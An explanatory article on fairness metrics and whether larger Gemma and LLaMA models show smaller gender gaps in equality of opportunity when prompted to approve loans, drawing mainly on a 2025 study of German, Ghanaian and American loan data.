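# Are larger language models fairer? Model size and equality-of-opportunity gaps in Gemma and LLaMA

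## What is an equality-of-opportunity gap, and what makes one model larger than another?

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. People also use these models for other tasks, such as answering questions or deciding whether to grant someone a loan. When a model makes yes-or-no decisions about people, it may serve one group better than another. An equality-of-opportunity gap is one measure of this. It is the difference between two groups in how often the model approves people who deserve approval. If a model approves 90 of every 100 men who would repay a loan and 75 of every 100 women who would, the gap is 15 percentage points.

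Developers usually release a model in several sizes, and the larger ones do better on most tests of ability. That doesn't guarantee they are fairer, but there is reason to hope so, because a model that made no mistakes would approve every deserving applicant in every group, and the gap would be zero. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, which proposed the measure, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) pointed out that more accurate predictors meet their standard more easily. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) compared model sizes directly by giving the same loan applications to two sizes each of Google's Gemma and Meta's LLaMA.

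### Size, family and version

A model's size is the number of parameters, or weights, it learns in training. Model names give a rounded count. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) lists 9.24 billion parameters for the 9B model and 27.23 billion for the 27B model. In each model, roughly a billion of these belong to a lookup table that turns word pieces into numbers, and the rest process those numbers. The 27B model has only four more layers than the 9B model (46 versus 42), but its layers are much wider.

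A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer releases under one name and generation. Gemma 2 comes in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and LLaMA 3 comes in 8, 70 and 405 billion. Researchers studying the effect of size compare models within a family, because models from different developers also differ in training text and design. Even so, the size ratio between the smaller and larger model can vary widely. The 27B Gemma has about three times as many parameters as the 9B, while the 70B LLaMA has nearly nine times as many as the 8B.

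In the newest model families, a single parameter count is no longer enough to tell which model is larger. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced two models, Scout and Maverick, with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each word piece passes through only part of the network. Both use 17 billion parameters at a time, but Scout stores 109 billion in total and Maverick stores 400 billion. Google offers a Gemma 4 model that stores 26 billion parameters and activates 4 billion per word piece. Gemma 2 and LLaMA 3 are dense models, which use the whole network for every prediction, so a single count is enough to compare their sizes.

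Each size also comes in two versions, base and instruction-tuned. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes how Meta trains both. The team first trains a model to predict the next word piece, using about 15 trillion word pieces. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. To produce the instruction-tuned version, the team trains it further on examples of requests with good responses and on people's preferences between responses. Google's Gemma Team uses a similar process. Meta labels the tuned version "Instruct" and Google labels it "it". A comparison of sizes should use either base models or tuned models throughout, since otherwise an effect of the extra training could be mistaken for an effect of size. Azime and colleagues tested both versions at both sizes in both families, eight models in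 all, plus two that other researchers had adapted for finance.

Bank records are stored in tables, but language models read text, so researchers first write out each row as text, which is called serialization. One format in the loan study begins "age is 32, sex is female". In zero-shot prompting, the model receives only the applicant's details and the question. In few-shot prompting, the prompt also includes a few examples from other applicants with the correct answers, but the model's weights don't change. Azime and colleagues tried two, four, six and eight examples, with equal numbers of men and women. To get a decision, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the permitted answers.

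### The gap and its relatives

All the measures come from three facts about each applicant: the group A (here men or women), the true outcome Y (1 if the person is qualified, which in lending normally means that they repay), and the model's decision Ŷ (1 if it approves). The true positive rate of a group is the share of its qualified members whom the model approves:

TPR = qualified people approved ÷ all qualified people = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = group)

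The equality-of-opportunity gap is then

TPR(men) − TPR(women)

A positive gap means the model approves qualified women less often than qualified men, and a negative gap means the reverse. Azime and colleagues interpret the sign the same way.

The statistical parity gap, which many authors call the demographic parity gap, compares approval rates and takes no account of who is qualified:

approval rate(men) − approval rate(women)

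Hardt and colleagues consider equal approval rates a poor test of fairness. A lender could pick out the good borrowers among men, approve women more or less at random, and still pass if it approved the same percentage of each group. And if the groups repay at different rates, a perfect predictor would fail.

Equalized odds is a stricter standard that Hardt and colleagues proposed in the same paper. It brings in the false positive rate, the share of unqualified people whom the model approves:

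FPR = unqualified people approved ÷ all unqualified people = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = group)

A model satisfies equalized odds only if both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. To turn this into one number, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, take whichever difference is larger:

max(|TPR(men) − TPR(women)|, |FPR(men) − FPR(women)|)

The accuracy gap treats both kinds of mistake alike. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right, approvals and denials together, and the gap is

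accuracy(men) − accuracy(women)

The weighted F1 score measures performance and has nothing to do with groups. For each possible answer, "approve" and "deny", one works out the precision (of the people who got this answer, how many should have?) and the recall (of the people who should have got it, how many did?). Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

and the weighted score averages the two F1 values, each weighted by the share of people for whom that answer is correct. It runs from 0 to 1. Some such score has to stand beside any fairness gap, because a constant classifier, a model that gives everybody the same answer, has a gap of exactly zero.

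### An invented lender

Suppose that 200 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and that 100 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A model sorts them like this:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, approved | 90 | 30 |
| Qualified, denied | 10 | 10 |
| Unqualified, approved | 10 | 20 |
| Unqualified, denied | 90 | 40 |
| All applicants | 200 | 100 |

The rates follow by division:

| | Men | Women | Men minus women |
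|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.33 | −0.23 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.20 |

A woman who would repay has a 25% chance of being refused a loan, while a man who would repay has a 10% chance. An auditor who looked only at approval rates would miss this, because the model approves half the men and half the women. It would also pass the "80% rule" from US legal writing, which compares the two approval rates as a ratio. The rates match only because the model also approves 20 women who will not repay. These false approvals produce its equalized-odds score of 0.23. The disparity doesn't show up in the model's weighted F1, which is a respectable 0.83 (0.83 for "approve" and 0.84 for "deny").

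A flawless model would instead approve 100 of the 200 men and 40 of the 100 women, exactly the qualified ones. The equality-of-opportunity gap and the accuracy gap would both fall to zero, but the statistical parity gap would rise from zero to +0.10.

Researchers use the absolute value of the gap when they care only about the distance from equality. They have to do so when they average over several datasets, since gaps of +0.10 and −0.10 would otherwise cancel. Tenorio and colleagues define all their gaps on tabular data this way. Whether a gap shrinks also depends on its absolute value. For example, a move from −0.08 to +0.03 raises the signed number but brings the groups closer together. However, the absolute value doesn't show which group is disadvantaged, so a model that favours men by 5 points looks the same as one that favours women by 5 points.

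### Why a lender might measure it, and what the number misses

When a lender wrongly denies an application, the applicant misses out on a loan and the lender loses a good customer. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, a 2018 paper on fairness in lending and similar decisions, recommends equality of opportunity when wrongful denials are more worrying than wrongful approvals.

Hardt and colleagues calculated what the various rules would cost a lender. They used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, split into four racial groups, and imagined a lender that makes money only on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single cutoff score for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but Black applicants who would not default had a much harder time getting a loan than such applicants from other groups. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2%, and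 equal approval rates 69.8%. They also argue that an equal-opportunity rule gives lenders a reason to predict better. A lender that predicts badly for a small group must lend to more of that group's bad risks to reach enough of the good ones, and it pays for the defaults. Without such a rule, bad predictions hurt the applicants, who can do nothing about them.

For regulators, the legal idea that fits a gap is disparate impact, in which a practice looks neutral but falls harder on a protected group, because a gap is evidence about effects and not intentions. In the United States this idea has lost much of its federal backing. Berry (2026) reported in August, in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing such claims. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, the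 rule that puts the Equal Credit Opportunity Act into practice. Two organisations represented by the National Consumer Law Center sued over that change on October 29, according to the center's announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360 counts it as the second such case in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. American lenders therefore face little federal pressure to measure their gaps while the courts consider whether the older protections should return.

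Wherever it is used, the equality-of-opportunity gap leaves out false approvals. The invented lender approves a third of its unqualified women and a tenth of its unqualified men, and changing those figures would not change the gap. False approvals still matter, because a loan that someone cannot repay hurts the borrower as well as the bank.

The formula also treats the recorded outcome as the truth, though Hardt and colleagues warn that the record may be unreliable or biased. If "qualified" means only that a loan officer once approved the applicant, then a model that copies the officers' prejudices perfectly has a gap of zero.

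Hardt and colleagues also prove a more general limit, using two imaginary lending settings. In one, the most accurate score relies on a stand-in for group membership, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, it uses only wealth or income, which differs between the groups and determines who repays. Most people would judge the two scores differently, but they chose the numbers so that decisions, outcomes and groups are related in the same way in both settings. Any test that uses only those three facts must give the same result for both, so they offer their measure as a way to find problems that deserve a closer look, not as proof of fairness or unfairness.

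### What "fairer" could mean

People who ask whether larger models are fairer may want to know whether the gap shrinks as the parameter count rises. But the gap can close while leaving qualified applicants of both sexes worse off. This would happen if a small model approved 90% of qualified men and 75% of qualified women, and a larger model in the same family approved 70% of each.

So we should ask separately whether the worse-off group does better in absolute terms, that is, whether the larger model approves more of the qualified women. The gap can also grow while that group does better. If the small model approves 60% of qualified men and 50% of qualified women, and the large one approves 95% and 80%, the gap has grown from 10 points to 15, but 30 more of every 100 qualified women get a loan. Someone who cares about equal treatment will object to the large model, though a woman who needs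 a loan would probably prefer to have it assess her application.

It also matters whether either thing happens reliably. Two sizes of one family allow only one comparison, and on any one dataset the gap has to rise, fall or stay the same. To support a claim about scale, the gap must change in the same direction across datasets, prompt wordings, families, and base and tuned versions. Such a claim is in effect a forecast that a bank could use to guess what would happen to its own applicants if it replaced a 9-billion-parameter model with the 27-billion one.

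## What did the loan-approval study find when it compared sizes?

Azime and colleagues found no consistent effect of size. Their main fairness results allow twelve comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. The larger model's equality-of-opportunity gap was smaller in five comparisons, larger in four, and equal in three. On average, instruction tuning changed the gap more than a change in model size did.

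Azime and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in August 2025 and published the final version that November in the *Findings* volume of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. The fairness figures and the wording about model size are the same in both versions.

### The applicants

The study uses three datasets of loan applicants, from Germany, Ghana and the United States. The German dataset is an older public collection of 1,000 people. Each is marked as a good or bad credit risk, and the data includes 20 other details about each, such as savings, housing and length of employment.

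Sackey and Amponsah (2018), in *Gender Discrimination in Commercial Banks' Credit Markets in Ghana*, took the Ghanaian records from commercial banks' application databases. They investigated whether the banks discriminated against women and found a credit gap between men and women. The outcome in these records is whether the bank granted the amount requested, so a woman the bank wrongly turned away counts as unqualified.

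The American records come from the dataset-sharing site Kaggle and include details such as income, credit history and loan amount. Chen's *Predicting Loan Eligibility Approval Using Machine Learning* describes what appears to be the same file and reports 614 records with 13 fields. Azime and colleagues give those two numbers for Ghana and put the American total at 1,451 records. But their list of the American columns has 13 entries, so they probably swapped the rows for the two countries.

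Men outnumber women in all three datasets. The researchers kept 80% of each dataset for training and tested the models on the other 20%, with the same proportion of women in both parts. That leaves 200 German applicants for testing and, if the rows are swapped, about 290 Ghanaian and 123 American ones. Only the qualified applicants affect the gap, so each figure is based on few people.

### From a table row to a decision

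Azime and colleagues wrote out each applicant's row in seven formats, although they count six. The default was JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. GReaT and LIFT, which take their names from earlier methods for feeding tables to language models, are closer to ordinary English. Three details about one applicant look like this:

| Format | The same applicant |
|---|---|
| JSON | {age: 32, sex: female, loan duration: 48 months} |
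| GReaT | age is 32, sex is female, loan duration is 48 months |
| LIFT | A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan for 48 months. |

The List format puts each detail on its own line, and Text turns each one into a short sentence. HTML and LaTeX use the markup codes of web pages and typeset documents. More natural text helped only for some models and datasets, although the researchers had expected it to help.

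For LIFT, the researchers also corrected misspelt column names, so some differences between formats may come from clearer labels. The labels were least clear in the Ghanaian data. One example record in the paper has columns called "xperience" and "locatn" and gives the applicant's sex as 1, without specifying whether 1 means a man or a woman.

The study puts each application into three differently worded prompts and reports the averages. One prompt begins "You are an expert LLM with extensive knowledge in financial analysis", and the others assign similar roles. All three ask whether the applicant is likely to repay. The permitted answers are "good" and "bad" for German applicants, "Yes" and "No" for Ghanaians, and "Y" and "N" for Americans.

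Each model's decision was whichever permitted answer it gave the higher probability, and the models did not write out a reply. If a model gives "Y" a probability of 0.30 and "N" 0.25, with the rest spread over other words, the applicant gets the loan, just as if the probabilities had been 0.90 and 0.01.

This method produces a decision in every case, even from a base model that might otherwise generate rambling text. It also means that a slight general leaning towards one of the two answer words can decide nearly every application, regardless of the applicant's finances.

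### The models and what they had to beat

Besides the eight LLaMA and Gemma models, Azime and colleagues tested FinMA-7B-full and FinMA-7B-NLP, two 7-billion-parameter models further trained on financial tasks. The researchers left out closed models because of the cost and because they would have had less control over the experiment.

They compared the language models with three crude rules: approve everyone, deny everyone, or decide at random. They also trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weights each detail about an applicant and combines them into a probability. They used the software's default settings and did not try to find the best conventional model. The logistic regression still had an advantage because it learned from hundreds of past applications with known outcomes, while the prompts in the zero-shot tests gave the language models none.

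### Did the larger models predict better?

The hope that larger models will be fairer depends on their making fewer mistakes. Azime and colleagues report only marginal changes in weighted F1, a measure of prediction quality, between LLaMA 8B and 70B, while Gemma's scores rose clearly from 9B to 27B. So only the Gemma results are much use for testing whether better predictions narrow the gap.

Even Gemma's improvement was uneven. On the American data the tuned 27B was the best model in every format except LIFT, and on the German data the tuned 9B was the worst. But on the Ghanaian data the two best results came from the tuned 9B with GReaT and the tuned 70B LLaMA with LIFT. Azime and colleagues also found that instruction tuning made the 9B Gemma less accurate, so some of the larger tuned Gemma's advantage may exist because tuning harmed the smaller one.

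None of the language models was good at the task. In the default format, no model of either size outperformed the logistic regression. On the German data, none of the ten did better than the best rule that gives everybody the same answer. Seven did on the American data, but only slightly. In other formats, a few models did modestly better than the logistic regression, including the tuned 27B Gemma on the American data.

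The outcomes are more predictable than the poor scores suggest. Chen trained a logistic regression on the 614-record Kaggle file, and it got 83% of the test cases right. One column, credit history, was strongly related to loan approval.

The language models improved when the prompt included a few solved examples. With examples, the best model for the American data was again the tuned 27B Gemma, but for Ghana it was the tuned 9B Gemma and for Germany the base 8B LLaMA. (In one passage of the paper, the best model for Germany is the tuned 70B LLaMA instead.) A lender choosing on performance alone would have picked one of the smaller models in two of the three countries.

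### The gap in twelve pairs of models

The table gives the equality-of-opportunity gaps that Azime and colleagues measured with JSON and no examples. As before, a positive gap means that qualified women were disadvantaged. The last column compares the gaps without their signs.

| Family and version | Dataset | Smaller model | Larger model | With the larger model, the gap is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
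| LLaMA base (8B, 70B) | Germany | 0.00 | −0.05 | wider |
| | Ghana | 0.00 | 0.00 | the same |
| | United States | 0.00 | 0.00 | the same |
| LLaMA tuned (8B, 70B) | Germany | +0.06 | +0.01 | narrower |
| | Ghana | 0.00 | 0.00 | the same |
| | United States | +0.02 | +0.03 | wider |
| Gemma base (9B, 27B) | Germany | +0.05 | +0.03 | narrower |
| | Ghana | −0.04 | −0.02 | narrower |
| | United States | −0.11 | +0.07 | narrower |
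| Gemma tuned (9B, 27B) | Germany | +0.01 | −0.02 | wider |
| | Ghana | +0.04 | +0.02 | narrower |
| | United States | +0.13 | +0.17 | wider |

The average gap, ignoring signs, is 3.8 percentage points for the smaller models and 3.5 for the larger ones. This difference is tiny, and several of the individual differences are no more than a point. On the German and American data, random guessing produced wider gaps than any of the language models, so chance could account for much larger changes than these.

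Of the four groups, only base Gemma had a narrower gap in the larger model every time. The larger model's gap was narrower in one of three datasets for tuned Gemma and in one of six comparisons for LLaMA. Several of LLaMA's gaps were already exactly zero, most likely because the models gave nearly everyone the same answer, so LLaMA had less room to improve.

In the American results for Gemma, whether the larger model was fairer depended on the version tested. Moving from 9B to 27B cut the gap from 11 points to 7 in the base models but widened it from 13 points to 17 in the tuned models. A lender would be more likely to use a tuned model, and on these data the larger tuned Gemma put qualified women at a greater disadvantage relative to qualified men than the smaller one did.

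The base models' gap shrank from 11 points to 7, but it also changed direction. The 9B model approved qualified men less often than qualified women, and the 27B model did the opposite. A lender that switched to the larger model would have reduced the disparity but shifted the disadvantage from men to women. The direction also reversed between the tuned Gemmas on the German data, though the gaps there were only one and two points.

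Azime and colleagues report the gaps without the true positive rates behind them, so the table doesn't show whether the larger models approved more of the qualified women. Qualified women may have gained or lost loans when the tuned Gemma's American gap grew from 13 to 17 points, and the same is true where gaps narrowed.

Larger size looks somewhat more helpful on the study's other fairness measure, the statistical parity gap in approval rates. The larger model had the narrower gap in four of the same twelve comparisons and the wider gap in one, and the other seven were ties. Three of the four improvements came from the base Gemmas again.

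The two measures can give conflicting results even for a single model. On the American data, the tuned 9B Gemma approved women more often than men overall, by 4 points, but approved qualified women less often than qualified men, by 13 points. The tuned 27B Gemma approved men more often overall, also by 4 points. The overall gap was therefore the same size in both models, but the gap among qualified applicants was wider in the 27B model.

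### "Highly sensitive to model scale"

In the text, Azime and colleagues write that Gemma's equality-of-opportunity scores are "highly sensitive to model scale". They say this directly after saying that Gemma's performance improves with size, and they describe the fairness results as the same pattern appearing again. A reader could easily conclude that Gemma's fairness improves with size too.

The study describes Gemma's gap as sensitive to size, which means only that the gap changes with size, in either direction. On the American data, the larger Gemma had a narrower gap among the base models and a wider one among the tuned models, and both results fit that description. Neither the description nor the twelve comparisons support the stronger claim that larger Gemma models are fairer.

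Most of the JSON results also show little sign of strong sensitivity. Five of the six Gemma pairs differ by only 2 to 4 points. In the sixth, the base models on the American data, the gap differs by 18 points, from −0.11 to +0.07. The remark about sensitivity refers to a chart that covers all seven formats, so Gemma's gaps may have varied more in the other six. The chart's bars are not labeled with their values.

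If the gap is highly sensitive to size, a bank that had tested the 9B model could not assume that its result would hold for the 27B model, even though the same company built both in much the same way. The bank would have to test again each time it changed model size.

### How far instruction tuning moved the gap

The same figures also give twelve comparisons between a base model and the tuned model of the same size. In the table below, "average movement" is the average distance between the base model's gap and the tuned model's gap. The distance takes the signs into account, so a change from −0.11 to +0.07 counts as 18 points.

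| Change | Average movement of the gap | Narrower | Wider | The same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the smaller to the larger model | 3.5 points | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| From the base to the tuned model | 6.0 points | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Tuning changed the gap more than model size did, and its effect was more consistent within each country. On the American data, tuning widened the gap in all four models, and each change went against women. The biggest change was in the 9B Gemma, from −0.11 to +0.13. On the German data, tuning narrowed the gap in three of the four models. On the Ghanaian data, it left the width of the gap unchanged in all four but reversed its direction in both Gemmas.

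Azime and colleagues conclude that tuning had little effect on LLaMA and that its effect on Gemma depended on the model's size and the format. On the American data, for example, they found that tuning made Gemma fairer in some formats and more biased in others. So the gap that widened in the JSON results might not widen for the same applicants in another format.

Training also mattered for the two finance models, which both have 7 billion parameters. On the German data, FinMA-7B-full had a gap of 16 points and FinMA-7B-NLP had a gap of 7. That 9-point difference is larger than the difference between the smaller and larger model in every pair except the base Gemmas on the American data.

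### Formats and examples

The gap also varied greatly between datasets. The same tuned 27B Gemma had a gap of −0.02 for German applicants, +0.02 for Ghanaians and +0.17 for Americans. A lender that knew only the German and Ghanaian results would have had no reason to expect a large gap for American applicants.

Format also mattered, though its effect is harder to quantify. Azime and colleagues report that GReaT and LIFT tended to raise F1 scores but also to increase disparities between men and women. The axis on their chart of gaps by format runs from about −0.4 to +0.2, whereas the JSON gaps for all ten language models lie between −0.11 and +0.17. This suggests that at least one model had a much wider gap in another format than any model had in JSON. The widest gaps may belong to the finance models, which the researchers say had the greatest disparities in certain formats.

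Adding examples to the prompt improved performance by 4.9% to 59.6% compared with using none. The first two examples brought the biggest gain, and further examples added much less. The effect on fairness was mixed. With eight examples, some formats produced gaps of more than 10 points on the Ghanaian data, whereas no language model had a gap above 6 points there with JSON and no examples. On the American data, fairness generally got worse with more examples.

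The choice of examples could explain part of this. Azime and colleagues used a fixed set for each number of examples, with equal numbers of men and women, but they don't mention balancing the outcomes. If the man repaid and the woman did not in a two-example prompt, the model might apply that pattern to later applicants. They also charted these gaps by format and country rather than by model, so we can't tell from their results whether larger models respond to examples differently.

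The results for formats and examples cast doubt on the idea that better predictions bring narrower gaps, because in both cases performance could rise while fairness fell. The logistic regression results cast similar doubt. It predicted at least as well as every language model in the default format, but its gaps of 8 points on the German data and 5 points on the Ghanaian data were wider than those of any of the eight LLaMA and Gemma models. It combined better predictions with a narrower gap than most of the language models only on the American data, where its gap was 1 point.

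### What the models were using

Azime and colleagues also tried to find out which details in an application drove the decisions. They replaced parts of the input with values from other test applicants and measured how this changed how strongly the model favored a given answer. They tested only smaller models, because the larger ones needed too much computing power. The results therefore can't explain why a 9B and a 27B Gemma had different gaps, and the researchers consider them inconclusive.

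In the American data, most decisions depended partly on the loan ID, a code that identifies the record. Chen recommends deleting this column because it doesn't help prediction, but Azime and colleagues left it in. The American data also produced the widest gap of any LLaMA or Gemma model in the default format, 17 points for the tuned 27B Gemma. If that model also reacted to record codes, some of its gap could come from which codes women happened to have.

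Azime and colleagues attribute the modest gains from examples mainly to "serialization format and dataset rather than model". They advise lenders to test any language model in several formats and on applicants from different regions. They also recommend keeping a well-tested conventional model as the baseline, and using a language model only to support decisions until it beats that baseline on both accuracy and fairness. In the default format, no language model of either size predicted outcomes better than the logistic regression, so none met that standard.

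## Why can a weak model show no gap at all?

A constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer, has an equality-of-opportunity gap of zero, just as a perfect model does. If it approves everyone, both groups have a true positive rate of 100%, and if it refuses everyone, both have a rate of 0%. A gap is possible only when a model approves some qualified people and refuses others, because it may then refuse a larger share of qualified people in one group.

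Both a very accurate model and one that only guesses can have a gap near zero. If a model in effect flips a coin for each applicant, it approves about half of the qualified men and half of the qualified women, although the two rates can differ widely by chance in a small test.

### The largest possible gap

How wide the gap can get depends on two numbers. Let p be men's share of the qualified applicants, and let t be the overall true positive rate, for men and women together. The overall rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their size:

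t = p × TPR(men) + (1 − p) × TPR(women)

Now call the gap g, so that TPR(men) = TPR(women) + g. Putting this into the first equation gives

TPR(women) = t − p × g

TPR(men) = t + (1 − p) × g

Both rates must stay between 0 and 1. The women's rate can't fall below 0, so g can be at most t/p. The men's rate can't rise above 1, so g can be at most (1 − t)/(1 − p). The smaller of these two limits applies:

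- if t is at most p, the largest shortfall of women is t/p
- if t is greater than p, it is (1 − t)/(1 − p)

In the worst case, the model ranks all the qualified men ahead of the qualified women. It then approves only some of these men if it approves few people, or all of them and some of the qualified women if it approves many. Žliobaitė (2015) used this ranking in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* to find the same limit for overall approval rates.

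Suppose 1,000 applicants are qualified, 820 men and 180 women, and the model approves 95% of them and refuses the other 50. If all 50 are women, it approves every qualified man but only 130 of the 180 qualified women, or 72%, a gap of 28 percentage points. If all 50 are men, it approves every qualified woman and 94% of the qualified men, a gap of only 6 points in women's favor.

The limits for other approval levels, with women still 18% of the qualified applicants, are:

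| Overall true positive rate | Largest shortfall of women | Largest shortfall of men |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

High accuracy therefore does little to protect a small group. If another 1,000 applicants are unqualified and the model rejects them all, its accuracy is 97.5%, but it may still reject 28% of the qualified women. To guarantee that qualified women's approval rate is no more than 5 points below qualified men's, the model would have to approve at least 99.1% of all qualified applicants.

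These figures are ceilings, and a real model may stay far below them at every level of skill. But they mean that two gaps of the same size can differ in seriousness. Žliobaitė suggests dividing a gap by its largest possible value, and gives an example in which a model predicts who has a high income from census data. In the data, the share of high earners was 19.9 points higher among men than among women. A logistic regression reduced the gap to 18.3 points, but it also predicted high incomes for fewer people (20.2%, against 24.7% in the data), which lowered the ceiling. As a share of the largest possible value, the gap rose from 54% to 61%.

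The same division works for the equality-of-opportunity gap. The invented lender in the first section refused 20 qualified people. If all 20 had been women, the gap would have been 50 points, so the lender's actual gap of 15 points was 30% of the maximum. For a constant classifier the maximum is zero, so the division is impossible and such a model can't look fair on the adjusted measure.

### LLaMA's zeros in the loan study

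In the loan study's default format, the base version of LLaMA-3-8B scored 0.00 on both fairness measures in all three countries. So did the "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone" baselines.

The test sets are small. The German one has 200 applicants, fewer than 100 of them women, so if a model had given a single woman a different answer from everybody else, the women's approval rate would have moved by more than a point. To score 0.00 on both measures in three countries while distinguishing between applicants, LLaMA-3-8B would have had to match the rates for men and women almost exactly every time. It is much more likely that it gave all or nearly all applicants the same answer. Azime and colleagues support this reading in their conclusion, which describes the models as "frequently defaulting to uniform approval or denial" when the prompt contained no examples.

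Near-perfect prediction can't plausibly explain the lack of a gap, because the model's F1 scores were poor. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) also points out that a highly accurate model can't have equal approval rates across groups that repay at different rates.

The gap would be 0.00 whether the model approved everyone or refused everyone, though the consequences for a qualified woman would be opposite. The study also averages its results over three prompts, so the model could have approved everyone under one wording and refused everyone under another. Weighted F1 can help distinguish these cases. If 70% of applicants are qualified, approving everyone scores 0.58 and refusing everyone scores 0.14. But only the individual predictions would show how many applicants, and which ones, got a different answer from the rest.

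This changes how to read the twelve comparisons between smaller and larger models. Seven of LLaMA's twelve results are 0.00 on both measures, and none of Gemma's are. In all three ties, both models were LLaMAs that scored 0.00 on both measures. In a fourth comparison, between the base LLaMAs on the German data, the gap went from 0.00 at 8B to −0.05 at 70B, which counted as "wider". That gap may have appeared only because the 70B model, unlike the 8B model, gave different applicants different answers. If we set aside these four comparisons as uninformative, the larger model had the narrower gap in five of the remaining eight and the wider gap in three. That is slightly better for the larger models than the original count, but still far from a consistent pattern.

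### When a model starts to tell people apart

A model that gives everyone the same answer has a gap of zero, so if it improves to sorting people imperfectly, its gap can only stay at zero or grow. Tenorio and colleagues saw this happen with two small Gemma base models. They asked the models to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, and compared the results for White and Black people. Their test set had equal numbers of high and low earners in each group, so giving everyone the same answer would be right exactly half the time.

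The table shows results with no examples in the prompt, and with four and eight examples balanced by race and income. The gaps are absolute values.

| | No examples | Four examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, accuracy | 50.0% | 66.3% | 60.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B, equality-of-opportunity gap | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 2B, accuracy | 50.0% | 64.7% | 57.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, equality-of-opportunity gap | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

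Without examples, neither model showed any skill or any gap. With four examples, both skill and the gap increased. Tenorio and colleagues suspect that the examples themselves introduced the racial disparity. But the models may already have been biased, and the bias may have become visible only once they stopped giving everyone the same answer. These results can't separate the two explanations. On a second dataset, about whether criminal defendants would reoffend, the researchers checked the predictions and found that the models put everyone in one class. They call the accuracy and fairness figures there "uninformative".

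Larger collections of models contain such cases too. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) uses the answers of 56 language models that had to say "True" or "False" to whether each of 2,000 online comments was toxic. Half of the comments mentioned Black people and half mentioned White people, and 29.4% of all the comments were toxic. Four models had a statistical parity gap of 0.0 and an accuracy of 70.6%, which is the accuracy a model gets by answering "False" every time.

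The paper is about choosing a model by weighing accuracy against fairness, and these four do well under that approach. The closest competitor is a Falcon model with an accuracy of 71.2% and a gap of 2.0 points. By this score, one of the four would be the best choice for a user willing to give up more than 0.3 points of accuracy to close each point of the gap, even though it would give that user a toxicity filter that never finds anything toxic.

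The same collection includes three sizes of Llama 2:

| Llama 2 size | Accuracy | Statistical parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 72.0% | 23.1 points |
| 13B | 47.9% | 15.5 points |
| 70B | 51.4% | 1.3 points |

Llama 2 70B classified barely half of the comments correctly, fewer than if it had always answered "False". Its small gap is therefore more like the result of random guessing than of good judgment, although the last column alone would suggest that Llama 2 becomes much fairer as it grows. In the original LLaMA family, by contrast, the 30B model had both the best accuracy (71.2%) and the narrowest gap (4.8 points), and the 65B model did worse on both.

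*HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests for language models, found that closed models predicted judgments of the European Court of Human Rights substantially better than open ones, but their disparities between groups were three to four times as large. The weaker models may have had too little skill to treat groups differently. It is equally possible that the closed models had learned a bias that the open ones lacked, and we can't tell which explanation is right by comparing models from different developers.

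### Abstention

A model can also avoid a measurable gap by declining to answer. The clearest evidence comes from BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about people in 11 social categories. The options for each question are two people or groups and "unknown". For example, a man and a woman attend an engineering event, and the model must choose which is the engineer. "Unknown" is correct unless the text identifies the engineer. If the text identifies the woman as the engineer, answering "unknown" is a mistake that researchers call over-abstention.

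BBQ's bias score starts from the answers that name one of the two. It takes the share of these that follow the stereotype, doubles it and subtracts 1, so that 0 means an even split and 100% means the stereotype every time. For questions where the text doesn't settle the matter, the score is then multiplied by the share of wrong answers:

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers ÷ answers naming someone − 1)

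Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 95% of these questions and follows the stereotype in 90% of the rest. Its score is 0.05 × 0.80, or 4%. The low score is partly reasonable, because a model that rarely names anyone rarely repeats a stereotype. But the score is weak evidence of what the model would do if it had to decide. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) urges caution about near-zero differences between groups for the same reason. Most of the models it tested answered "unknown" so often that few answers were left to compare, with LLaMA-3 the exception.

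*Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) tested ten models from three families on BBQ with five prompts. Larger models were more accurate in every family, but bias followed no simple trend with size. Gemma 3's accuracy rose from 39% at 1B to 72% at 4B and 92% at 12B.

They also compressed each model in five ways by storing its numbers less precisely, which gave 50 compressed versions. Compression seemed to reduce bias in 26 of these, which gave fewer biased answers than the original model. But 20 of the 26 also over-abstained more, avoiding more questions that they should have answered.

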